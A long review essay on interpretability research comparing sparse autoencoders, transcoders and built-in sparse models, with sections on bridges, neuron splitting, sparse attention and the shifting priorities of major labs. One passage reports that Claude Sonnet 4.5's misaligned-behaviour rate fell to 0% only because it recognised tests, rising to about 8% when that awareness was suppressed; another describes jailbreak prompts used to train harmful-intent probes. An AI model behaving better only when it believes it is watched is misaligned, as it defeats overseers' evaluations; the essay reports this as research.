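L_dense→sparse = Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

L_sparse→dense = Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here "error" is the normalised squared error, and KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. Sᵢ runs the sparse model from sublayer i to the end, and Dᵢ does the same for the dense model. The first term makes the translations accurate. For the other two, the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and the resulting predictions should match the dense model's own.

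Ideally, any mixture of sublayers from the two models would work. A model with four layers has eight sublayers, and each could come from either model, which gives 256 mixtures. The KL terms cover only the mixtures that switch models once, so there are 16 terms, two for each bridge.

Gao and colleagues used bridges to check whether a feature they had found in a sparse model also matters in the dense one. They pick one channel (one entry) of the sparse model's stream and record its activation on two prompts that differ in the feature. They then add to the dense model's activations

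strength × r × (a′ − a) × v

where a is the channel's activation on the prompt in use and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. The vector v is the bridge's direction for that channel in the dense model, and r corrects for the different scales of the two streams. The strength runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the full difference.

The first test used a channel that is positive for one kind of quotation mark and negative for the other. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers moved the channel toward its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

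The second test used the difference between a line containing "while True", which ends in a colon, and one containing "return True", which doesn't. A second sparse model, connected by bridges to the same dense model, has a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". On a prompt ending in "return True", moving this channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues interpret this intervention as a partial edit of the dense model's record of how the line should end. The dense model may keep that information in several places, with this channel capturing only one of them.

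In both tests, a direction that the researchers understood by reading the sparse model had the expected effect on the dense model's output. This is better evidence about features than about mechanism, because the dense model could use the quotation-mark feature differently from the sparse model's circuit. Gao and colleagues also chose both channels by hand and tested only one dense model, which had four layers, so we can't tell how often the method would work.

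Even a perfect bridge wouldn't show that sparse models naturally compute as dense ones do, because the loss trains the sparse model to imitate its dense partner. That imitation is an advantage for someone who wants to explain one particular dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as those involving deception or refusals, since covering everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute. They also want to build a series of sparse models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, because they conjecture that some circuit patterns recur in sparse and dense models of every size.

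### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis treats a dense layer as a compressed version of a wide sparse one, which is a reason to expect sparse and dense models to be closely related. Korznikov and colleagues tested part of this idea by compressing a layer of Sparse Transformer into 1,024 dense neurons. The dense copy missed 7.8% of the variation in the sparse layer's output.

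To see how the copy stores each sparse neuron t, they looked at the tokens where t fires, averaged the activation of each dense neuron s over those tokens, and scaled the averages to add up to one:

a(s | t) ∝ average activation of s when t is active

By this measure, each sparse neuron is stored mainly in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron draws mainly on about 150 sparse ones. The second number roughly follows from the first, because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one. If each sparse neuron is spread over 20 dense neurons, the average dense neuron is shared by 8 × 20 = 160 sparse ones.

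The dense neurons' weight vectors also resembled the matching mixtures of sparse ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 by chance. A similarity of 0.60 means that the predicted mixture accounts for 0.60², or 36%, of the vector's squared length, so the mixture is clearly present, but the other 64% lies in other directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that often fire together are stored in similar sets of dense neurons. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between their distributions averaged 0.29, compared with 0.44 for neurons that tend not to fire together. I put little weight on this result because two sparse neurons that fire on the same tokens have the same average dense activations on those tokens, so the measure will show similar storage however the dense layer works. Under the superposition account, we would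 expect the opposite, because features that are active together interfere most when they share neurons.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary dense models got their mixed neurons by compression. The copy was trained only to match the output of a sparse layer whose features were already fixed. A dense model learns its features and how to pack them at the same time, while learning to predict text, and it may learn features that a top-k model never would.

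A closer test could use the 1,024-neuron dense model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same stories from the same random seed. It predicts text about as well as Sparse Transformer, and no one trained its neurons to match the sparse ones. If the dense model's neurons also turned out to be mixtures of sparse neurons, that would be much stronger evidence that the two kinds of model share features. The two residual streams may use different directions, so the comparison would first need something like a bridge to translate between them.

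### Expanding a dense layer into a sparse one

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) starts instead from finished models and tests the hypothesis that their dense MLPs already do something close to a sparse computation. Boix-Adsera trained new layers to copy the middle MLP of three small language models, using 10,000 or 100,000 experts with one neuron each. A router picks a few experts for every token, so the new layer works much like a top-k layer, except that it uses separate weights to select a neuron and to set its activation.

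For two of the models, Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M, some sparse copies matched dense copies with eight times as many active neurons. The advantage disappeared when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The sparse structure therefore depends on both the layer's weights and the activations it receives from real text.

Whether a few active experts can replace a dense layer depends on the inputs. Suppose a layer has to copy its input, and every input is one of d perpendicular directions. A layer with one expert per direction can do this with a single expert active for each input, while a dense layer needs at least d neurons because its output has to be able to point in all d directions. Boix-Adsera proves a more general version, in which each input combines k nearly perpendicular directions from a dictionary and k experts are enough to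 approximate any linear function. The same assumption, that activations combine a few directions from a dictionary, leads researchers to train SAEs. But if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a small set of experts can't even copy them.

The sparse copies also contain a dense part. Boix-Adsera got the best results by keeping some neurons active on every token, with as many of these neurons as active experts. In a test on Pythia-70M with 256 active neurons, a layer with 128 always-active neurons and 128 chosen by the router left 2.3% of the variation unexplained, compared with 3.0% when the router chose all 256. Part of what an ordinary MLP does may therefore be hard to express as a choice of a few units.

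A dense layer can imitate a sparse one, and a sparse layer can imitate a dense one fairly well, but this shows only that individual layers can behave alike. Boix-Adsera measured how well the copies match, not whether their neurons have one meaning or resemble SAE latents. Many different sparse layers might copy the same MLP equally well, in which case we couldn't tell from a good copy which units the model uses.

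### Whether transcoders rediscover the model's neurons

Transcoders are also sparse copies of dense MLPs, so we can test whether different copies contain the same units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained pairs of top-k transcoders, each with 64 active latents, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in a pair differed only in random seed. A latent recurs if the other transcoder has a latent whose input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The table also shows how many of the recurring latents match one of the model's own neurons by the same test.

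| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Recurring latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

A dictionary about 30 times larger has only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents. The layer has 20,480 units if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, so even the largest transcoder has only about as many recurring latents as the layer has units. At most widths, more than half of the recurring latents match neurons. The others might be real features that the neurons store in superposition, but they might also be by-products of training that happen to recur.

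The study's second test comes closer to testing mechanism. It compares the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are matrices giving the effect of a small change in each input on each output. If the transcoder computes as the MLP does, the two should be similar. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The latents that match neurons reached the same figure alone, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the model's strongest neurons and discarding the rest did as well as the full transcoder or better. A similarity of 0.3 is low, so a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs fairly well while responding quite differently to small changes in its input.

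The latents that don't match neurons also stay close to where they started. In a top-k transcoder with 262,000 latents, their input directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with about zero for the latents that match neurons. When every latent started at a neuron's direction instead, 92% resembled a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5) after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Both transcoders reached the same reconstruction loss, so the units a transcoder finds depend largely on the starting point and aren't determined by the loss.

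Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In one case study, the transcoder latents that match these neurons had the strongest effect on the model's sums, and removing their contributions cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This fits the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in the same model. But in another case study, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red" and had no neuron just for red. Transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into units that do mean "red". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate some real mixtures, but leaves open whether the model uses the separated features.

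Latents that match neurons are much rarer in early layers. The Jacobian test also covers only small changes to a layer's input, not the larger changes researchers make when they switch a feature off. Still, in later layers a dictionary's latents often match neurons the dense model already had. We can't conclude that a top-k model would have learned those neurons too, because nobody in this study trained one.

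### Splitting neurons without any error

If a model's own neurons are the most stable units but many have several meanings, one could try to split them. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this without approximation. The method collects the inputs that activate each neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributes, which is that unit's activation times the weight connecting it to the neuron. If a neuron responds to both dogs and oceans, different units should drive it in the two cases, so a clustering algorithm groups the inputs by which units contributed. The neuron becomes several subunits, one per cluster, and each weight goes to the subunits whose clusters rely on it most. If no cluster clearly dominates, all the subunits share the weight equally.

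Suppose a neuron reads four units with weights (0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2). The first unit drives its response to dogs, the second drives its response to oceans, and the other two contribute to both. The neuron can be split into a dog subunit with weights (0.8, 0, −0.25, 0.1) and an ocean subunit with weights (0, 0.6, −0.25, 0.1). If the four units have activations (1, 0, 0.4, 0), the dog subunit outputs 0.7 and the ocean subunit outputs −0.1. Their sum is 0.6, the same as the original neuron's output.

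Bağcı and colleagues tested the method mainly on image models. The table shows results for DINOv2 with an expansion factor of 8. Coherence is the similarity among the inputs that most activate a unit, and the next column shows how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole test set.

| Units | Coherence | Predictability from one concept | Classification accuracy | Variation reproduced |
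|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Top-k SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7% | 82.2% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

The subunits are clearer than the SAE latents on both measures and more consistent across repeated runs, and the model's accuracy doesn't change. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron, but this doesn't show that the model uses them. Any division of the weights, even a random one, has the same property, and the later layers receive only the sum. The relevant evidence is the clarity scores and the effects of changing individual subunits. In an image-captioning model, suppressing subunits linked to one object removed it from the caption and disturbed the other objects less than interventions on SAE latents did.

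DUNE also lacks the short list of active units that makes a top-k layer readable. Its subunits are mostly nonzero and sometimes negative, and subunits of different neurons can stand for the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues compared how clear the subunits and the latents are, but did not test whether the two methods find the same concepts. The subunits give a clearer view of the dense model's neurons, but they don't show whether a top-k model would use similar units.

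### Making a finished model's attention sparse

A redesigned model might also differ from an ordinary one in its attention, which top-k MLPs leave dense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further with a penalty on attention links, through which one token position reads from another. Each link has a gate whose probability of opening depends on how well the two positions' query and key vectors match. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a set limit.

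On average text, the models behave almost as they did before losing most of their links. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

Their mechanisms changed more. For two tasks, Draye and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by importance before and after the extra training. About 40 to 50% of the top heads were the same, well above the roughly 7% that two random sets of ten would share among GPT-2's 144 heads. But within each head, only 5 to 10% of the sparse model's links were among the dense head's strongest, compared with 2 to 5% for heads paired at random.

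Part of this difference may arise because the dense GPT-2's later layers direct a lot of attention to the first token, which usually carries little information, and the sparse version stops doing this. Some of the dense model's strongest links may therefore have mattered little. Draye and colleagues still conclude that the training reorganises the computation and doesn't just remove unimportant links, and they regard this as the purpose of the method. A circuit found in the sparse version is therefore only a hypothesis about the original GPT-2.

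### Putting a dictionary inside the model

A transcoder can also replace an MLP permanently, which gives an ordinary model a top-k layer. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder that had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active. The model's loss rose to that of an early version of Pythia that had seen only 25% of the training data. An SAE in the residual stream at the same layer raised the loss further, to about that of a version that had seen 10%. The other layers had learned to work with the original MLP, and the experiment did not retrain them to work with its replacement.

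Paulo and Belrose also tested whether written descriptions of the latents could replace their real activations. A language model read each latent's description and a passage of text, then predicted how strongly the latent would fire. When the researchers used these predictions instead, the model containing the transcoder did about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero. The descriptions were too broad, correctly ruling out only about 80% of the cases where their latent was off. Even at 99%, the predictions would switch on about 330 latents by mistake, when only 32 should be on.

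A model trained with top-k layers would have the same problem. Sparse Transformer has 8,192 neurons per layer with eight active, so neuron descriptions that are wrong 1% of the time would switch on about 80 neurons by mistake. The layer's output is an exact sum of its neurons' contributions, but a description of the layer in words may still be a poor replacement for it.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) adapted the model to a finished SAE. They inserted the SAE, froze it, and added a small correction to the model's weight matrices, so that a layer that had computed Wx now computed Wx + ABx, where A and B are much smaller than W. They trained only A and B, to make the model's predictions with the SAE in place match those of the original model. Training took only 15 million tokens and removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss that the SAE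 had caused in the Gemma 2 models.

The gains were larger with several SAEs at once. With seven in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. Most of the repair seems to be simple, since with a single SAE, correcting only the next layer gave 88% of the improvement from correcting all the later layers.

A model could match the original's predictions through a different computation, so Chen and colleagues compared its activations in the layers after the SAE with the original model's. The activations were slightly closer after the correction than before it, which suggests that the adapted model hadn't switched to a very different computation. The loss still got worse on 37% of tokens. The dictionary stayed the same, so the method doesn't bring its latents any closer to the features of the original model. The dictionary's AutoInterp score was almost unchanged, at 0.830 compared with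 0.832.

With a top-k SAE permanently in place, later layers receive only what the active latents carry, so the adapted model is a top-k model at that layer. Unlike TopK LM, it learned its features as a dense model before the top-k rule was added. Its units are therefore more likely to stand for features of the original model, though any feature missing from the dictionary is also missing from the adapted model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model under study may be unacceptable for some purposes, and they haven't yet shown that the adapted model gives more faithful circuits.

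## Which route researchers have preferred, and why

Researchers at Anthropic first tried to build language models whose neurons were easier to interpret, then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The other large companies took up SAEs in 2024. In 2025 a team at OpenAI returned to the earlier approach and trained sparse models. Google DeepMind's team lost much of its enthusiasm for SAEs that year but did not switch to training sparse models.

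### Anthropic's switch, 2022 to 2023

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, pointed out that interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer networks whose design they also control. They used that control to replace the MLP's activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Multiplying each neuron's activation by its softmax share is a softer version of the top-k rule. Softmax turns a vector into positive shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest entries, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector with one strong neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over many neurons therefore comes out weaker than one with its own neuron, which should push training towards dedicated neurons.

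In blinded experiments, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons in models that used the softmax linear unit (SoLU) activation function, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest model. Used alone, SoLU made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed that penalty by adding a layer normalisation after the function, which subtracts a vector's average and divides by its spread.

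The SoLU researchers came to suspect that the repair, a normalisation step after SoLU, let superposition back in. If eight neurons have inputs (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), SoLU shrinks each 1 to about 0.18, but the normalisation then produces (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same output it would have produced without SoLU. The spread-out feature therefore reaches the rest of the model at full strength, and looks faint only in the activations the researchers read, which they took before the normalisation. They concluded that SoLU probably made some features readable by hiding others, but still thought it a net gain.

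Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic then tried much stricter sparsity, down to one active neuron at a time. They say they expected such models to predict text much worse, but would have accepted this because a model whose neurons each had one meaning would have been very useful for research. In 2023 they gave up because the neurons still had mixed meanings. They called the approach "more fundamentally non-viable" and supported this with the four-feature example, in which training for next-token prediction favors a neuron with two meanings.

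Their explanation gives no figures for the sparse models, such as how wide the layers were or how many neurons were mixed, so other researchers could check the argument but not the experiments. They doubted that a change of architecture could make a language model *fully* monosemantic, but that doesn't rule out a model in which most neurons have one meaning.

### Scaling dictionaries, 2024

In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained SAEs with millions of latents or released large collections of them. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, which would have made most other interpretability work easier.

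The same team later judged that, in the six months after Bricken and colleagues published, it had learned little about whether this hope was realistic. SAEs had scaled to frontier models without breaking, and new designs had reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be good enough for a given purpose.

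### Google DeepMind's negative results, March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore chose a practical task that could be stated without mentioning interpretability. They tried to detect from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, and compared SAEs with the simplest alternative, a linear probe, which classifies an activation using a weighted sum of its entries.

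The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless examples contained harmful text inside an innocent instruction, such as a request to count the words in that text. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocent instructions that had not appeared in training.

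The researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do well on new kinds of prompts. A linear probe that uses thousands of activation entries can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a classifier that uses only one or a few SAE latents should have to rely on the concept itself. All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit the training data. An SAE classifier with about 20 latents did fit it and also handled new examples of the same kind, but, contrary to the team's prediction, it was distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt.

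Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs lacked chat-specific features because they had trained them on ordinary documents. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but on new kinds it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the retrained one. If these are AUROC scores, the 0.048 drop means that a harmful prompt ranked below a harmless one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. The SAE therefore discards some information that was useful for the probe's task.

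The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless set contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too.

The result also has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would fail. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Its latents may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so choosing a few latents gives no protection against the accidental ones. Better training could fix only the second of these problems.

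Smith and colleagues changed course because of other evidence as well as this experiment. They cite similar failures in removing knowledge from models and in steering them, and a parallel study of classifiers, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In that study, SAEs looked promising for finding accidental patterns and for classifiers that read many tokens, but the researchers then matched the results with simple methods that use no SAE. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that this happened repeatedly, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

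Lamsiyah and colleagues report more mixed results in a wider review. They describe a study in which SAE classifiers on Gemma beat classifiers that read only the last token's activation, but note that Kantamneni and colleagues found a smaller advantage for SAEs against stronger baselines. They also report a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, where a steering direction computed from the ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

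Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour, where there is no labelled concept to train a probe on.

These results are sometimes a reason to doubt dictionaries, but not to prefer top-k layers. If harmful intent is a loose mixture of many concepts, no single neuron in a top-k model would represent it either. Neither Takahashi and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues tested their models on this kind of task.

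### OpenAI's return to sparse training, November 2025

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 work on top-k SAEs, also led its work on weight-sparse transformers. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it took the new approach because earlier work started with tangled networks and tried to untangle them, whereas training could produce an untangled one from the start. It presents this approach as a complement to analyzing dense models, and as a very ambitious bet.

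In a short summary, Gao and colleagues write that their sparse models are so expensive to train and run that the method will probably never produce a frontier model directly. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They mainly want to build a fully understood model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which researchers could learn how such systems work in general. Commenting on the summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would help researchers understand something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

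OpenAI suggests two ways to avoid the high compute requirements. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, which take less compute to run. The other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models. The first would bring OpenAI's work close to the sparse autoencoder route again.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, December 2025

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from 1 December, Nanda (2025) described a broader change at Google DeepMind, where his team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the reasons. Models had become capable enough to raise new questions that researchers could study directly. Ambitious interpretability work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that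 reason at length and act in complicated environments.

The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at noticing that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner directions.

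*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* also sets a high bar for research on toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to the models that matter. This is a serious objection to built-in sparsity as it stands, since its clearest results come from a five-layer model trained on children's stories and small models trained on Python code. The objection applies less to dictionaries, which researchers can train directly on a frontier model.

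Leo Gao replied later that month in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a bug by printing values one at a time. Full understanding, in his comparison, is like using a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects knowledge of why a method works to still apply when AI systems are built differently, while a method that only seems to work may fail without warning.

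Gao accepts that research needs measurable progress, but thinks that ambitious work already has good measures. One is the kind of test that Paulo and Belrose ran, which replaces a unit's activations with predictions from its written description. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, which fits Paulo and Belrose's result. Gao sees the low scores as a reason to keep going, because there is so much room to improve.

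Gao supports his claim of progress by comparing two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a model works out who receives an object in a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained its models to be readable, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

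One commenter objected that no one can fully understand a model, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold. The commenter added that the narrower goal of answering particular questions more reliably is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition. The list doesn't have to match the model's own units exactly or reconstruct its activations well, as long as the predictions are right.

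### Dictionaries in training and explanations in words, 2026

Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, proposes to use dictionaries while a model is learning. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, describes splitting the effect of a training example into labelled parts. For each SAE latent i, the method computes

average over tokens of zᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

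Here zᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the residual stream affects the training loss. In Goodfire's example, a model trains on mathematics problems answered in a pirate's voice. The calculation separates latents for mathematics from latents for pirate speech, and the aim is to let the model learn only the mathematics.

Goodfire explicitly rejects building fixed structure into the model, arguing that training gets around obstacles. For instance, if researchers simply remove the directions for pirate speech from the gradient, the model learns to express it through other directions. Goodfire uses different algorithms that it says avoid this problem. It also admits that SAEs may miss curved or otherwise more complicated structure, and that the meanings of a model's parts drift during training, which can make an SAE's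 dictionary out of date.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards explanations in ordinary language. According to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs and similar tools have taught its researchers a great deal, but someone still has to interpret their output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add that an SAE can only describe an activation as a sum of entries from a fixed list with unpredictable gaps. Kantamneni had led the earlier study in which simple classifiers matched SAEs.

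The method uses two copies of the model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both copies for making the squared distance between h and the reconstruction small. Like an SAE, this is an autoencoder, but it uses a few paragraphs of text in place of the active latents.

The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variation, roughly the range given by Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for GPT-4's SAEs, though the models and layers differ. The descriptions have already helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into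 English but not the replies.

The descriptions can also contain false statements about the text the model was reading, although their general theme is usually right. The training objective requires only that a description help the second copy rebuild the activation, not that it be true or even readable. With this method, Anthropic has gained convenience over SAEs but given up an explicit list of units. The method is also further from an exact account of the computation than top-k layers are.

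### Built-in sparsity as a research tool

Academic interest in redesigned models has grown over the same period. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey presented at a language-processing conference in July, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write that analysis after training has "long dominated" the field. They call a method intrinsic if its readable parts belong to the model's own computation, so that changing one changes the output. Their main argument for such methods is the fidelity gap, the difference between a separate tool's account of a model and what the model does. They think recent designs can still perform competitively, but Takahashi and colleagues' results on school science questions show that this is not yet true of every design.

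The work from October 2026 gives sparse models a more modest purpose. Korznikov and colleagues offer Sparse Transformer mainly as a testbed for other methods, although they also suggest that extra width could make larger sparse models practical. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports a third option, which is to read the strongest neurons of an ordinary model without training a sparse model or a dictionary. These neurons match or beat learned dictionaries when a classifier may use only a few units. They do worse on fine-grained concepts, and a smaller share of the influence in their attribution graphs passes through readable units.

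### The reasons for dictionaries

The most persuasive reason to use dictionaries is largely convenience, since they work on models that already exist. Someone who wants to know why Claude or Gemini gave an answer has no sparse version to examine. Supporters of built-in sparsity reply that bridges can connect a sparse model to a dense one, at least for a narrow kind of text. Their evidence is two hand-picked features in one small dense model.

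Researchers have also preferred sparse autoencoders because they leave the model being sold unchanged. Experiments support this reason, since top-k and weight-sparse models predict text worse than dense ones or need more compute to run. But this matters only to someone who wants to sell the sparse model. For a model built for study, the relevant worry is whether it is too weak or too unusual for findings about it to apply to other models.

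A researcher can also replace a dictionary when methods improve. Smith and colleagues did this midway through their project, retraining their SAEs on conversations without changing the chat model. A researcher with a disappointing top-k model has to train another model. Supporters of top-k layers can answer that a new dictionary brings new units, so any circuits traced with the old one need checking again. Replacing a dictionary also helps only if researchers can tell which dictionary is better, and reconstruction error turned out to be a poor guide.

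Anthropic's claim that sparse architectures cannot work rests partly on unpublished experiments and partly on a mathematical argument. The argument is sound for very narrow layers, but Sparse Transformer is evidence that wide layers can do much better than Anthropic's experience suggested, at least on children's stories. Nobody has shown the same for a large model of general text, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2023 but still applies to models of the size that matters most to companies.

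### The reasons for built-in sparsity

A top-k layer is exact by construction, so no experiment is needed to show it. Defenders of dictionaries can reply that an approximation may be enough, and Smith and colleagues themselves argue that one could debug a strange behaviour or detect deception without finding all of a model's true features. An exact layer also does not guarantee a faithful explanation of a whole behaviour. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the pruning method found small circuits that worked differently from the model they came from.

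The case that top-k layers give more stable units rests partly on experiments and partly on argument. SAEs trained from different seeds learn many different latents, while a top-k unit keeps its position throughout training. Goodfire lacks this continuity when a dictionary goes out of date. But a unit's meaning can change even if its position doesn't, and no one has yet compared top-k models trained from different seeds.

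Using sparse models as a known answer for testing SAEs and transcoders has the best experimental support. Korznikov and colleagues ran such a test on artificial data. Sparse Transformer extended it to a model trained on text, where the transcoder did much better than the SAE.

Google DeepMind's objection to tiny models applies here too, since a method's ranking on children's stories may not hold on a frontier model. The objection is weaker here because the SAE missed most of the directions even under conditions that favoured it. So far, the most practical result of training sparse models is the advice that people studying dense models should try a transcoder before an SAE when they want to explain an MLP.
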